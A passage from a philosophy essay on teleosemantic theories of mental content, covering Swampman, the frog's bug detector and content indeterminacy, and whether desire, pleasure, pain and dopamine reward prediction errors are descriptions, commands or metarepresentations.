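| Neander | What selection favoured the sensory system for responding to | Small thing moving jerkily | 0 |
| Shea | The correlation that explains the task function without a further link | Venomous spider | 90 |

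None of the theories gives the answer "spider", although that is the most natural description of the circuit and what people mean when they call it a spider detector. That answer would make 30 firings mistaken. The category also includes spiders that it didn't help to pull back from, and it leaves out other things that set off the detector.

The difference between 0 and 90 arises because Dretske and Neander focus on what the detector picks up, while Millikan, Papineau and Shea focus on what made the reaction worthwhile. Withrington combines the two for animal signals, requiring that what a signal represents both explain the benefit and be among the signal's normal causes. That doesn't obviously settle the spider case, because venomous spiders caused ten of the firings through their movement, not their venom. Philosophers have mostly debated this question using the example of a frog that snaps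 at small dark moving things.

### Swampman

All five theories make content depend on history, at least for an innate circuit. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by pure coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. This replica, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to greet Davidson's friends and write philosophy articles. Millikan had described a similar accident in 1984.

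Davidson and Millikan both concluded that Swampman has no thoughts, but for different reasons, as Millikan explains in *On Swampkinds* (1996). Davidson thought that Swampman can't recognise anyone because he has never met anyone before. Millikan put more weight on his lack of evolutionary history. Swampman has no ancestors, so his organs have no proper functions. He would pull back from a venomous spider as quickly as anyone, but his alarm would not be about spiders or anything else, so it would not be a mistake if a centipede set it off.

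Many people find this hard to believe, especially of fear. Many philosophers think conscious experience depends only on a person's present physical state. If so, Swampman feels afraid when the alarm goes off, and it presumably seems to him that something nearby is dangerous, which looks like a state with content. Dretske denied that experience depends only on the present state. Neander and Papineau have held instead that a creature can be conscious without its states being about anything. Each reply requires denying something that many people find obvious.

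Millikan's reply depends on real kinds, groups whose members resemble one another for a good reason, so that we can learn about some by studying others. Davidson belongs to one real kind with Swampman, because they have the same physical structure, and to another with the rest of us, because of common descent. No real kind contains both us and Swampman, except the kind containing all physical objects. Human psychology therefore doesn't cover Swampman. Millikan says that thinking would be no more his brain's function than making good cannibal soup, so nothing makes his brain's activity correct or incorrect.

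Shea finds this incomplete because it doesn't explain why content should depend on ancestry. A human and Swampman, by contrast, would fall off a cliff in the same way, because gravity applies to both regardless of ancestry.

Shea's own answer uses two imaginary swamp creatures. Catcher reliably catches objects that fly past, while Misser reliably reaches a little to one side, so that they glance off its hand. If success were whatever a system reliably does, Misser would succeed every time, and an accident that turned Catcher into Misser would do it no harm, since it would only swap one kind of success for another. A history of selection or learning provides a reason to call one outcome a success and the other a failure. Without that difference, correct and incorrect representation would have nothing to explain.

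This is a better reply than Millikan's for simple circuits, because it shows what history adds. Shea doesn't extend it to human thought, and accepts that a swamp human might have conscious thoughts with content from the start. He also thinks that even a simple swamp system would soon acquire functions by learning or by keeping itself alive. Swampman's alarm would begin to acquire a function the first time it prevented a bite.

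Papineau also argues that teleosemantics describes what representation is in the actual world. Chance replicas don't exist here, so it doesn't matter if a merely possible one would have thoughts. Critics such as Peter Schulte reply that if content consists in a certain history, then nothing could have content without it. Other philosophers have abandoned the historical account of function. For Bence Nanay, roughly, a trait has the function of doing whatever *would* contribute to the organism's fitness, so Swampman's alarm has a function as soon as he exists. This avoids the problem, but his account of function has drawn heavy criticism.

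Evolution also provides a more realistic case, since there was at some point a first animal in which a mutation connected jerky movement to pulling back. Selection had not yet acted on the connection, so on Neander's definition it had no proper function. The animal's alarm was therefore about nothing, even though its descendants' alarms had the same wiring and were about something. Papineau can't dismiss this animal as a mere possibility. The result is less surprising if content is meant to explain why a circuit's reactions succeed and why the circuit still exists, because the first mutant had no past success to explain.

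### Do the theories presuppose a representing system?

Papineau claims to explain representation "without presupposing it". To avoid Harnad's problem of needing a further reader, he treats interpreting as acting rather than having another thought. The monkey interprets the call as meaning "eagle" by looking up.

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that theories of this kind still assume too much, because they require that something downstream *uses* the state to guide behaviour. Wu doesn't object to their appeal to natural selection, which doesn't involve representation. Once a system has mechanisms organised to use its states to guide behaviour, teleosemantics can explain why a state represents spiders rather than centipedes, but it doesn't explain how any system came to have states that represent anything at all.

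How serious the charge of circularity is depends on what "use" means. In an innate alarm, a nerve pathway runs from the detector to the muscles that pull the body back. We can describe this pathway, the mutation that created it and the advantage that preserved it without presupposing representation, so the charge seems to fail for innate alarms.

Wu, though, is asking about a more demanding kind of state, in which the system's operations are sensitive to what the state is about and the system's own organisation, not merely an outside observer, registers a mismatch as a failure. The spider detector has neither feature. When it fires at a centipede, it does not register the mistake, whereas an adult can realise that the thing on the wall is only a centipede and correct the thought. Wu's objection is therefore stronger when these theories are used to explain the adult's thought than when they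 are used to explain the infant's alarm.

Tyler Burge would go further and deny that the infant's alarm represents anything. He objects that teleosemantic theories imply that representation is nearly everywhere, even in bacteria and plants, where content adds nothing to the biological explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge holds that representation begins with perceptual constancy, the ability to register an object's real size, shape or colour as the distance or lighting changes. Some defenders of teleosemantics accept that bacteria have representations. Schulte instead follows Burge and requires constancy in any mechanism that produces sensory representations.

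Whether the spider detector meets that requirement depends on how it works. A circuit that treated a small spider nearby and a large one further away as the same blob would have no size constancy. If it had no other constancy either, it would have no content on Schulte's version of the theory, and none of its 100 firings would be correct or mistaken.

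## Cue or category: the indeterminacy problem

The detector a frog uses to catch flies is simpler than the circuits behind a person's fear of spiders, and neuroscientists found out early what makes it fire.

### The frog's eye

Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) report in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* that frogs hunt by sight but ignore things that keep still. A frog surrounded by food will starve if none of the food moves. It will leap at anything that is the size of an insect or worm and moves like one, including a bit of dangled meat.

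Lettvin and colleagues wanted to know what the frog's eye sends to its brain. Earlier researchers had tested eyes with small spots of light, but the team also wanted to use things that a frog might eat or flee from. They placed each frog in front of a grey aluminium hemisphere, 14 inches across, and used a magnet behind it to move small objects over its inner surface. Meanwhile they recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve and from the ends of these fibres in the midbrain.

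They found four main kinds of fibre. One responded to sharp edges, moving or still, another only to moving edges, and another to dimming light. The fourth kind responded to small dark objects with curved outlines. They called these fibres net convexity detectors and thought them the most remarkable.

A convexity detector fired when a small dark object, up to 3 degrees wide, passed through its part of the visual field, and it fired more if the object moved in jerks. It did not respond to the straight edge of a large dark object. When the experimenters moved a dark square 8 degrees wide through a field 7 degrees wide, the detector fired if a corner came first but not if a side did. It did not fire when they waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the frog. It fired strongly when they moved a fly-sized object over the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph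 and moved both together.

Lettvin and colleagues concluded that the eye's message to the brain is "already highly organized and interpreted". Withrington notes in *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication* that they described frogs as having bug detectors. But the recordings show only which features make the fibre fire: size, darkness, a curved outline and movement against the background. Bugs and lead pellets can both have all of these features. The frogs also lay still throughout, so the recordings don't show which fibres make a frog snap.

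Bergman (2021) points out in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?* that real frogs use several visual cues and vary their strike with the distance and angle of the prey. Philosophers usually simplify this to a single inner state that occurs when something small and dark moves past, and that makes the frog snap.

### Small dark thing, fly or food

The state might represent a small dark moving thing, a fly, or frog food. Suppose that a frog snaps at four things, all of them small, dark and moving:

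| What the frog snaps at | State represents a small dark moving thing | State represents a fly | State represents frog food |
|---|---|---|---|
| A healthy fly | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A poisonous fly | Correct | Correct | Mistaken |
| A dangled bit of meat | Correct | Mistaken | Correct |
| A lead pellet | Correct | Mistaken | Mistaken |

In 1990 the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection cannot determine which of these contents the frog's detector has. If all flies, and only flies, in the frog's habitat are small dark moving things, then every snap that catches a fly also catches a small dark moving thing. So if snapping at flies helped frogs survive, snapping at small dark moving things helped just as much. We can describe the detector's function either way, but if its content depends on which description we choose, that content isn't a natural fact about the frog.

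Fodor's argument also seems to allow stranger contents. Our frog's ancestors never met a pellet, so a detector of "flies or pellets" would have been as successful as a detector of flies. Millikan replied that the content has to help explain why the detector succeeded in the past, and pellets never fed a frog. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga adds that Fodor could as easily have chosen "fly or flying pig". Artiga takes this to be a general puzzle about artificial categories and sees no special reason for a theory of content to solve it.

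The choice between the three ordinary contents is harder, and remains even if we drop the unrealistic assumption about the habitat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Neander's example of antelopes with an altered form of haemoglobin. The new form took up more oxygen, which let the antelopes climb higher to richer summer pasture and become healthier. Selection favoured it for all of these effects. Similarly, the frog's detector responded to small dark moving things, which helped the frog catch them and get food. Each step helps explain why frogs have the detector.

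Philosophers call contents near the start of this sequence "low" and those near its end "high". Manolo Martínez describes the choice between them as a trade-off. The frog's state is true more often if its content is low, such as "small dark moving thing", but a true state is worth more to the frog if the content is high, such as "food".

### Near and distant causes

Some of the rival contents are different stages in one causal chain. Fred Dretske's example was a kind of ocean bacterium that oxygen harms. Tiny magnets inside it line up with the earth's magnetic field and direct the bacterium down into sediment with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacterium may swim up instead and die. This looks like an example of what Dretske was looking for, "nature's way of making a mistake".

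However, we could also say that the magnets' function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. They did this correctly when the bar magnet was there, so on this description there was no misrepresentation. The magnets indicate sediment only *by* indicating the field, and selection for indicating sediment was also selection for indicating the field. The frog's state likewise depends on a pattern of light on its retina, which a convincing film of a fly would also produce.

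Millikan's theory handles this well because it bases a signal's content on what its consumer needed. Light on the retina does not feed a frog, and magnetic north does not protect a bacterium from oxygen. Neander has a separate rule to exclude near causes, but several critics doubt that it fits with the rest of the theory. Peter Schulte thinks it does fit but assigns the wrong contents in some cases, arguably including smells.

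### How specific a content

Even if we agree that the state is about the thing in front of the frog, that thing has many properties. A fly is an insect, it is nutritious, and it may also be non-poisonous. Millikan's own descriptions have picked out different properties. In 1990 she wrote of "an edible bug", and in 1991 that the firing means frog food.

Her theory seems to add further conditions to the content. Neander's example is the male hoverfly, which chases females. Chasing a female helped his ancestors to reproduce only if she was fertile and lived long enough to lay eggs. So the male's state should mean something like "fertile female who will not be eaten soon", and he would be mistaken whenever he chased a female that a bat was about to catch, which few people find plausible.

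Millikan answered that the producer must be sensitive to whatever the state represents, and hoverflies cannot pick up signs of fertility. The trouble is that by sensitivity she means only correlation. A detector correlates with fertile females if

P(fertile female | firing) > P(fertile female),

and a detector of females will normally pass this test, because most females are fertile. Martínez worked out the probabilities in more detail and reached the same conclusion. A stricter notion of sensitivity would exclude fertility, but it might also exclude food, since a frog can't see that a fly is nutritious.

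Papineau tries to limit what the state could represent by considering only what the consumer does on its own. He holds that the job of the frog's consumer is to catch flying insects, so the state represents a flying insect. Bergman asks why its job isn't to catch non-poisonous flying insects, since the frog has no other system for avoiding the poisonous ones.

Artiga's solution starts from the relations between the rival properties themselves. His main example is a group of neurons in dragonflies that fire when a small target moves in a certain direction, and that steer the dragonfly towards it. Suppose at first that dragonflies eat only mosquitoes. Artiga's procedure then has two steps:

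1. List the properties that explain how the consumer succeeded in the past, as Millikan's theory requires. The list might be *P* = {mosquito, small, flying, nutritious, not poisonous}.
2. Find the member of *P* that best explains why the others tend to occur together.

In the second step, Artiga considers every ordered pair of properties and keeps the pairs in which the first helps to explain the second. Being a mosquito explains having wings, because we know a good deal about how such insects grow them. It also explains being small and being nutritious. Being small does not explain being nutritious, nor does being nutritious explain being small. Being a mosquito therefore comes first in the most pairs, so on this account the neurons represent mosquitoes.

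This gives a natural answer in many cases. Honeybees collect water to cool the hive, which works because water is liquid and evaporates. Being water explains both properties, so the bees represent water, as biologists also say.

The procedure doesn't pick out a single kind of prey for animals with a varied diet. Real dragonflies also eat aphids and leafhoppers, and being a mosquito doesn't explain why an aphid is nutritious. Artiga accepts that the content is then something like "mosquito or aphid or leafhopper", for which "bug" is a fair approximation. A frog's state would presumably be about bugs for the same reason. The procedure also takes its list from Millikan's theory, so it can't correct any mistakes that theory makes about what belongs on the list.

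### When the cause is not the benefit

A fly both triggers the frog's state and feeds the frog. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures, the kimu, for whom the trigger and the benefit have different sources. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a mechanism that responds to red. These kimu enjoy the resulting state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise or some red flowers. The mutation spreads only because this keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn.

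On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf here. Pietroski found this absurd, because the kimu may never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one. If somebody planted a red flag among a group of snorf, the kimu would eagerly walk up to it. On Neander's theory, the state represents red, because selection favoured the visual system for responding to red.

Millikan accepts the consequence. She says that a state need not represent what causes it. If it had to, a tortoise could never think that something was food, because nutritional value is invisible. Carolyn Price defends her, arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason for climbing a hill than seeing red. But wanting to see something red is reason enough to climb a hill, and it also explains why the kimu would approach the flag. Pietroski seems to have the stronger argument here. Artiga's procedure does not avoid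 the consequence, because seeing red plays no part in how climbing the hill protected the kimu.

Withrington points to real cases with the same structure. Many animals avoid predators by living where predators are scarce, without recognising predators or their absence. Spix's disc-winged bat roosts inside rolled leaves and calls from there to guide other members of its group. The leaf protects the bats from predators, but biologists describe the call as conveying the roost's location rather than its safety.

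### Letting science decide

Intuitions differ about what frogs represent, so several philosophers have proposed testing theories of content against the contents that scientists use in their explanations. Neander (2006) and Schulte (2012) argued that Millikan's theory fails this test. In standard theories of vision, the brain represents an object's surface features, such as size and movement, before any deeper properties that matter for survival. Millikan's theory implies that some simple animals represent only the deeper property.

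Neander also thought it odd to say that a healthy frog makes an error when it snaps at a pellet, because its visual system is working as it should. People often make mistakes without any malfunction, but Neander attributed this to our reliance on learning and inference. Errors are clearer in frogs with brain damage. When the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, is damaged, frogs will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own legs.

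Withrington accepts the test but thinks that Neander and Schulte misread the results. The biologists they cite, Jörg-Peter Ewert and David Ingle, studied which small moving stimuli trigger prey-catching in frogs and toads, but described this as research into how the animals recognise *prey*. On this reading, the frog recognises the prey animal itself by its movement, and nutrition explains why the ability evolved.

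*Frogs recognize prey* (Withrington 2024) applies two tests to the frog, benefit and normal cause, which Withrington has since extended to animal signals. As a description of what the frog recognizes, "nutritious thing" fails the normal-cause test and "small dark moving thing" does not explain the benefit, which leaves "prey". On this account, a frog that snaps at dangled meat is mistaken even though the meat would feed it. This fits Lettvin and colleagues' remark that meat can fool a frog.

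The causal test is hard to apply consistently, though. If it covers the *things* that cause the state, it includes prey animals, but also every nutritious fly. If it covers only the *properties* that cause the state, it rules out being nutritious, but also being a prey animal, and leaves only size, darkness and movement. Withrington's best reason for settling on "prey" is that biologists do, but Withrington also allows that scientists may assign other contents for other purposes, such as describing the steps of visual processing. Science then supports more than one content for the same state.

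### Accepting several contents

Bergman concludes that the frog's state has no single content and that this is harmless. Theorists cannot agree even on what a successful theory should predict about the frog, and Bergman thinks the best explanation is that there is no unique fact to find. Withrington would reply that biologists do agree, so disagreement among philosophers is weak evidence for this.

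Bergman has a better argument that indeterminacy is harmless. The word "bald" has no exact boundary, but we can still use it, because it definitely doesn't apply to a man with a full head of hair. The frog's state is also indeterminate only within limits. It might mean a small dark thing, a fly, or food, but not a distant helicopter. A talking frog that heard an English sentence with the same indeterminacy could still decide where to aim.

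Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, treats the rival contents as separate standards that all apply to the state. When a frog snaps at a pellet, its state meets the standard "there is a speck" but fails "there is an insect". The standards do not conflict, because an insect is also a speck. Bergman now thinks that vagueness is probably a different phenomenon, but the account does not depend on the comparison with vagueness.

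The drawback of Bergman's account is that we can no longer simply ask whether a state is true, because it can be correct in one respect and mistaken in another. Most philosophers regard truth as all or nothing. Partial correctness seems acceptable for a frog's state, but much harder to accept for a person's belief that there is a spider on the wall, and Bergman agrees that human beliefs have determinate contents. Bergman attributes the difference partly to learning, relying on a proposal Dretske made in 1986.

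### Learning new routes to the same thing

Even if the bacterium had a light sensor as well as its magnets, its inner state would not have to represent low-oxygen sediment. It could represent "magnetic north or dim light", a disjunction of two near causes, and a third sensor would only add another cause to the disjunction.

Dretske thought the situation changes if an animal can learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing. No fixed list then covers all the near causes that may produce the state during the animal's life. The distant thing is what these causes have in common, so Dretske concluded that the state's function is to indicate it.

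Bergman tests this with an imaginary frog. Someone keeps shooting BB pellets past it, and each pellet follows the pop of the gun. The pellets are hard and unpleasant to swallow, so the frog learns not to react to small dark things that follow a pop. If its state represented small dark moving things, the trained frog would now miss many of them, and learning would have made it less accurate. It seems more sensible to say that the state was about flies, or edible things, all along, and that the frog has become better at recognising them.

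This is persuasive but not conclusive. Schulte suggested to Bergman that the content might change along with the triggers. On this view, the state at first means "small dark moving thing", and after training it means "small dark moving thing that did not follow a pop". The drawback is that the frog is then accurate both before and after training, so training never corrects a mistake. The early pellets did not fool the frog, and it merely stopped looking for one sort of thing and began looking for another. The person in Christiansen and Chater's example who took shadows for a man could escape every charge of error in the same way.

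Another objection is that Dretske excluded only fixed lists of near causes. The state might represent an open-ended disjunction of whatever near causes the animal now uses, or will come to use, as signs of flies. A defender can answer that these causes have nothing in common except being signs of flies, so nobody can say what belongs on the list without mentioning flies. But even if we need to mention flies to describe the list, the state's function could still be to indicate that one of the current signs is present. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the success of Dretske's solution as controversial and refers to an exchange between Justin Garson and Schulte.

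Bergman's frog learns from the unpleasant feel of a pellet in its mouth. It would learn nothing from a soft pellet that tasted like a fly, even if the pellet had no food value. The frog's learning therefore converges on things that feel and taste right, and it relies on an innate reaction with its own fixed cues. This gives some reason to think that the state is about the thing caught rather than light on the retina, but it does not settle whether the state is about a fly, food or something soft with the right taste.

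Bergman agrees that a variety of triggers cannot fully settle what a state represents, and adds that a variety of uses is needed too. A person who believes that there is a fly in the room can open a window or cover the food. Both actions rely on there being a fly in the room, so that is what the belief represents. The frog's state has essentially one use, to make the frog snap.

### An alarm with a learned trigger

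The spider alarm begins with a fixed trigger, like the frog's state, but later a friend's remark can also set it off. For Millikan and Papineau, the alarm still means that a venomous spider is here, provided that its consumer keeps the same function. If the friend truthfully reports a harmless spider and this sets off the alarm, the alarm is mistaken. Artiga's procedure would again leave the content unchanged, though the content it favours would be the kinds of spider whose nature explains both their venom and the way they move.

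On Neander's theory, the innate state represents a small thing moving jerkily. If the remark produces that same state while the spider sits motionless on the wall, the state misrepresents the spider, even though the person has good reason to be alarmed. Neander could reply that the theory covers only sensory states and that alarm caused by a sentence is not a sensory state. The adult's alarm would then need a separate theory.

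Withrington's two tests, designed for simpler cases, could also be applied here. A truthful remark has a spider among its causes, because the friend saw one, so learning the new trigger need not change the content. If content follows the triggers, as Schulte suggests, the alarm would come to mean something like "jerky movement or talk of a spider". It would then be correct even when the friend was joking, which is a good reason to doubt the suggestion in this case.

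On Dretske's proposal, the learned triggers help make the alarm about something beyond its original cue, but what the alarm is about depends on how the person learned them. Many people who fear spiders have never been bitten by one. If they learned to react to the word "spider" because they heard it when they saw something scuttling, their learning converged on things that scuttle, and venom played no part in it. Similarly, if the kimu learned to follow a scent to the red flowers, they would go on following it as long as it led to something red, even into a valley full of snorf.

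## What reward, pleasure and drive signals represent

The spider alarm and the frog's prey detector respond to things outside the animal. Hunger depends on the state of the body, and it can make an animal search for food even when none is nearby. Hunger could be a description, something like "energy is low", or a command, something like "eat". Philosophers disagree about which it is, and they have the same disagreement about pain, pleasure and the reward an animal gets from a sweet taste.

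Descriptions and commands fail in different ways. Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the man comes home with margarine and both pieces of paper have "butter" on them, the detective's record is wrong, but the shopping list isn't, because the man's mistake was in what he bought.

Ruth Millikan thinks that the simplest signals both describe a situation and direct a response. She calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle books. The beaver's splash means both that there is danger here and that nearby beavers should dive. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* (Pain and Mann, 2024) explains the two sides separately. The signal describes the condition its consumer needs, and commands the effect its consumer has the function of producing. In more complex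 animals, one signal can describe a situation without calling for any particular act, and another can call for an act without being tied to particular circumstances.

If hunger both represents the body's need for food and directs the animal to eat, either function can fail without the other. When a starving rat finds nothing to eat, its hunger is accurate but the directive goes unsatisfied. If an experimenter switched on the hunger circuit of a rat that had just had a full meal, and the rat ate, its hunger would be inaccurate but the directive would be satisfied.

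### What a desire is for

Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) explains desire through reinforcement. An outcome reinforces behaviour if it makes the animal more likely to repeat what it just did. *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) describes Dretske's example of a rat that gets a reward for pressing a lever while a light is on, and so learns to press the lever when it sees the light. But food will train a rat this way only if the rat is hungry. For Dretske, hunger is a desire for food because it is the state in which food reinforces behaviour. This account identifies what a desire is for without mentioning anything else the animal thinks or wants.

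Dretske needs a reason to say that the rat wants food rather than a taste or a burst of brain activity, because the pellet, its taste and the resulting brain activity all reinforce the rat's behavior. An electrode that produced the same activity directly would also train the rat. De Font-Reaulx (2026) argues in *Evidentialism about Reward* that this is a general problem for theories that identify reward with an innate signal. If we wanted the signal itself, the best possible life would consist of pressing a button that produced it. Yet people regard compulsive doomscrolling as a problem, and can sometimes resist it when they think about it.

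J. T. Whyte wanted an account of desire in order to complete a theory of belief. On that theory, the belief that some food is poisoned is a state that combines with a person's desires to cause whatever would satisfy them *if* the food were poisoned. The theory would go round in a circle if it then explained desires through beliefs. Whyte therefore looked for basic desires that we can explain without mentioning beliefs. He proposed that a basic desire is for an outcome O if two things are true:

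1. O would make the desire go away.
2. It would do so in a way that reinforces whatever the person did to get O.

Both conditions are needed. A hard blow to the stomach might end a craving for cherries, but nobody repeats what led to the blow.

Whyte saw that someone can get what she wants without meeting these conditions. If someone slips cherries into Prema's handbag while she isn't looking, she has the cherries she wanted but goes on wanting them. She can also meet the conditions without getting what she wanted, as when she wants real cherries but eats convincing imitations, stops craving cherries and goes back to the same seller. In 1991 Whyte added that O must go on satisfying the desire however much Prema's perception improved. Anandi Hattiangadi objected that we can't say what counts as an improvement without first knowing what Prema wants. Better perception might also change what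 Prema wants, since a finer palate might lead her to want only cherries of a particular acidity.

Whyte's original rule works better for simpler urges, such as an urge for a cherry-like taste. An infant can satisfy this urge by having the experience, without noticing or believing anything about it. But the urge is then about the infant's own experience, not about fruit.

David Papineau holds that a desire is for the effect it has the biological purpose of producing. If a craving for sweet things exists because it made our ancestors eat sugary food, then it is a desire for sugary food, even in someone who has only ever tasted sweeteners. We can therefore say, without imagining perfect perception, that imitations don't satisfy it. But the craving's past success involved a chain of effects, from swallowing fruit to absorbing sugar, surviving and having children. If we took the last effect, every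 innate desire would be a desire for children. Papineau avoids this with the rule that a part's specific function is its most immediate effect, since later effects such as digestion are the job of other organs. The rule doesn't clearly determine whether the craving is for fruit, sugar or sweetness, so the frog problem recurs with effects instead of causes.

### Desire as treating something as a reward

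Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder identify desires with states of the brain's reward system. According to *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2025), they hold that to want something for its own sake is for the brain to treat it as a reward, meaning something that triggers reinforcement learning. In their example, an inexperienced dancer called Juan steps back at the right moment and his partner smiles. If Juan's brain responds with a positive learning signal, he wanted the smile, or something it stands for, such as his partner's approval. The desire is the lasting organisation of the brain that makes a representation of the smile contribute to such signals, rather than the signal itself, so Juan still has the desire when he is asleep.

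One argument for the theory comes from Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he comes across, but gets no pleasure from doing so and can give no reason for it. If desire is a disposition to act, then he wants the radios on, but he doesn't seem to. Arpaly and Schroeder can agree that he doesn't, because a disposition to act isn't enough to make something a reward.

Pober gives two counterexamples to the theory. Marge expects to hate frog legs, tries them to be polite, and loves them. Homer remembers loving Milky Way bars as a child, and his mouth waters as he unwraps one, but he finds it much too sweet. The reward system gives a positive signal in Marge's case and a negative one in Homer's. The theory therefore seems to imply that Marge wanted frog legs all along and that Homer didn't want the Milky Way.

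Arpaly and Schroeder could answer that Marge already wanted things that taste like chicken but didn't know that frog legs do, and that Homer wanted a certain taste and wrongly believed that the Milky Way bar would provide it. Pober accepts that this account is possible but thinks it gives them the wrong desires. On his revised theory, to want something is for the reward system to *expect* it to be rewarding. This implies that Homer did want the Milky Way, and that Marge began to want frog legs only after she had tried them.

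Pober's version fits ordinary talk about desire better, but neither version can explain where content comes from. Juan's desire is for a smile because a representation of a smile produces the learning signal, so we first need to know what makes that representation about smiles.

### Pain and hunger as commands

Colin Klein and Manolo Martínez argue that bodily feelings such as pain and hunger are commands. On this view, a pain in the ankle means roughly "protect this ankle", and hunger means "eat". This explains why pain moves people to act without a separate desire to avoid damage. Someone who merely learns that their ankle is damaged might not care, but a command already specifies what to do.

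They also argued from the mathematics of signalling, which lets us compare how much a signal reveals about the state that caused it and about the act that follows. Suppose a sprain, a fracture and a burn are equally common, each causes the same ankle pain, and the person always rests the ankle. Anyone who knew only about the pain could predict the act with certainty, but would have a one in three chance of naming the injury. The pain leaves no uncertainty about the act and log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of uncertainty about the injury, so by this measure it is mostly a command.

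The measure depends on how we classify the injuries, though. If we group all three as "damage that needs rest", the pain leaves no uncertainty about that either. Klein and Martínez could reply that the three injuries have little in common except that they need rest, so the description depends on the command. Phantom pain is a harder case for them. Many people would say that a pain in an amputated foot is misleading, but a command can't be false, so on their theory the only thing wrong with this pain is that nobody can obey it.

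Some philosophers extend the theory to everything pleasant or unpleasant. *The informational profile of valence* (Martínez and Barlassina, 2026) argues that pleasant and unpleasant states have the content of commands rather than evaluations because of their role in our mental lives. According to *Beyond good and bad* (Barlassina, 2020), a pleasant experience commands the person to get more of that same experience. This account doesn't fit anticipation very well. Someone who imagines a cold drink with pleasure usually goes to get one. If the pleasure meant "more of this experience", the person could obey it by just imagining more drinks.

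### Pleasure as a representation of value

In *On Valence* (2023), the philosopher Peter Carruthers defends the main alternative, that pleasure represents adaptive value and displeasure represents adaptive disvalue. He treats value and disvalue as magnitudes that can be represented without concepts, so an animal can represent one food as better than another without any idea of evolution.

In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers argues that when people choose between options, they imagine each one, and valuation circuits in the brain respond with some degree of pleasure or displeasure. On this account, pleasure can guide decisions and learning because it carries information about adaptive value, so adaptive value determines whether it is correct or incorrect. Carruthers also counts unconscious signals as pleasure, such as those the gut sends to the brain when it detects sugar or fat.

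Carruthers then argues that to want something is to represent it with pleasure built into the representation. On this account, desires can be correct or incorrect, as beliefs can, whereas most philosophers think they can only be satisfied or unsatisfied. Carruthers allows that a desire also includes an urge to act, which does work like a command. But he thinks the urge affects decisions only indirectly, because resisting it takes effort, and effort is unpleasant.

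Carruthers's theory explains anticipation better than Barlassina's does, because the pleasure of imagining a drink can be about the value of the drink. Its weak point is the choice of adaptive value as what pleasure represents, since pleasure in a sweet taste also carries information about sweetness and about what the animal will do next. Carruthers chooses the benefit that explains why pleasure evolved, which is the same kind of answer as saying that the frog's state represents food. His theory also implies that a couple who enjoy sex while using contraception may be overestimating its adaptive value, which is not what most people mean by a mistaken pleasure.

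De Font-Reaulx proposes a less specific kind of value, called basic value, which the mind tries to estimate and maximise. A reward signal is evidence about basic value, much as light on the retina is evidence about how far away an object is. Our estimate of distance is about the distance rather than the light, and a value estimate is likewise about basic value rather than the reward signal. This explains why pressing the button would be no achievement, since it would only create misleading evidence. But de Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, and leaves open whether anything in the world makes a value estimate accurate. For example, someone could organise their life around holiness even if nothing were holy. Until we know what would make value estimates accurate, the theory doesn't determine when a reward signal is misleading.

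### An error signal about an expectation

One signal in the reward system seems to be about another representation in the brain. Some dopamine neurons in the midbrain signal the *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. Researchers have challenged this account, but *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025) describes new experiments that support it.

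In a simple model, an animal keeps an estimate *V* of the reward that each action usually brings. When an action brings a reward *r*, the brain works out the error

δ = *r* − *V*

and uses it to revise the estimate:

new *V* = *V* + αδ.

The learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1. In Starkweather and Uchida's version of this rule, the prediction starts at 0, so the first unexpected rewards change it a lot and later ones change it less and less.

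Suppose α is 0.5 and pressing a lever brings 6 drops of juice on average. A rat that expects 4 drops presses the lever and gets 6. The error is 6 − 4 = +2, so its estimate rises to 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 5. If the rat had expected 10 drops, the same 6 would have produced an error of −4 and lowered its estimate to 8. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, a review, also notes that the same reward causes a positive error after a small prediction and a negative error after a large one.

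Shea (2012), in *Reward prediction error signals are meta-representational*, argues that such a signal is about the content of the estimate. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The estimate *V* represents the average reward for an action, so an estimate of 4 drops is wrong if the average is 6.
2. The error signal depends on how far this represented amount differs from the reward that has just arrived.
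3. The mechanism that receives the signal uses it to revise *V*. This makes the estimates more accurate over time because the signal matches that difference.
4. The signal is therefore correct only if the content of *V* differs from the reward by the amount signalled.
5. A state is a metarepresentation if its correctness depends on the content of another representation.

Shea thinks the signal both describes and commands, like the beaver's splash. He takes it to mean that the estimate is wrong by a certain amount and that the mechanism is to revise the estimate up or down in proportion.

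The last step requires the signal to be about the content of a representation, not just about a thing that happens to be a representation. *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014), a blog post about Shea's paper, illustrates the difference with a price tag. Saying that the tag came out of a dot-matrix printer is a remark about the tag but not its content, whereas saying "that's less than it was last week" is a remark about the price it represents.

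A sceptic could try to interpret the error signal as being only about the world, so that it might mean "this reward is better than usual". Philosophers have argued similarly that an animal declining a difficult test need not represent its own uncertainty, because it might simply find a risky choice unattractive.

Shea's account has a good answer, because the proposed meaning doesn't fit what the signal does. In the example, 6 drops is the usual reward, so if the signal meant "better or worse than usual", both +2 and −4 would be false. Yet both improve the estimate, the first by moving it from 4 to 5 and the second by moving it from 10 to 8. We can explain this if the signal is about how far the estimate is from the reward, but not if it is about how far the reward is from its average.

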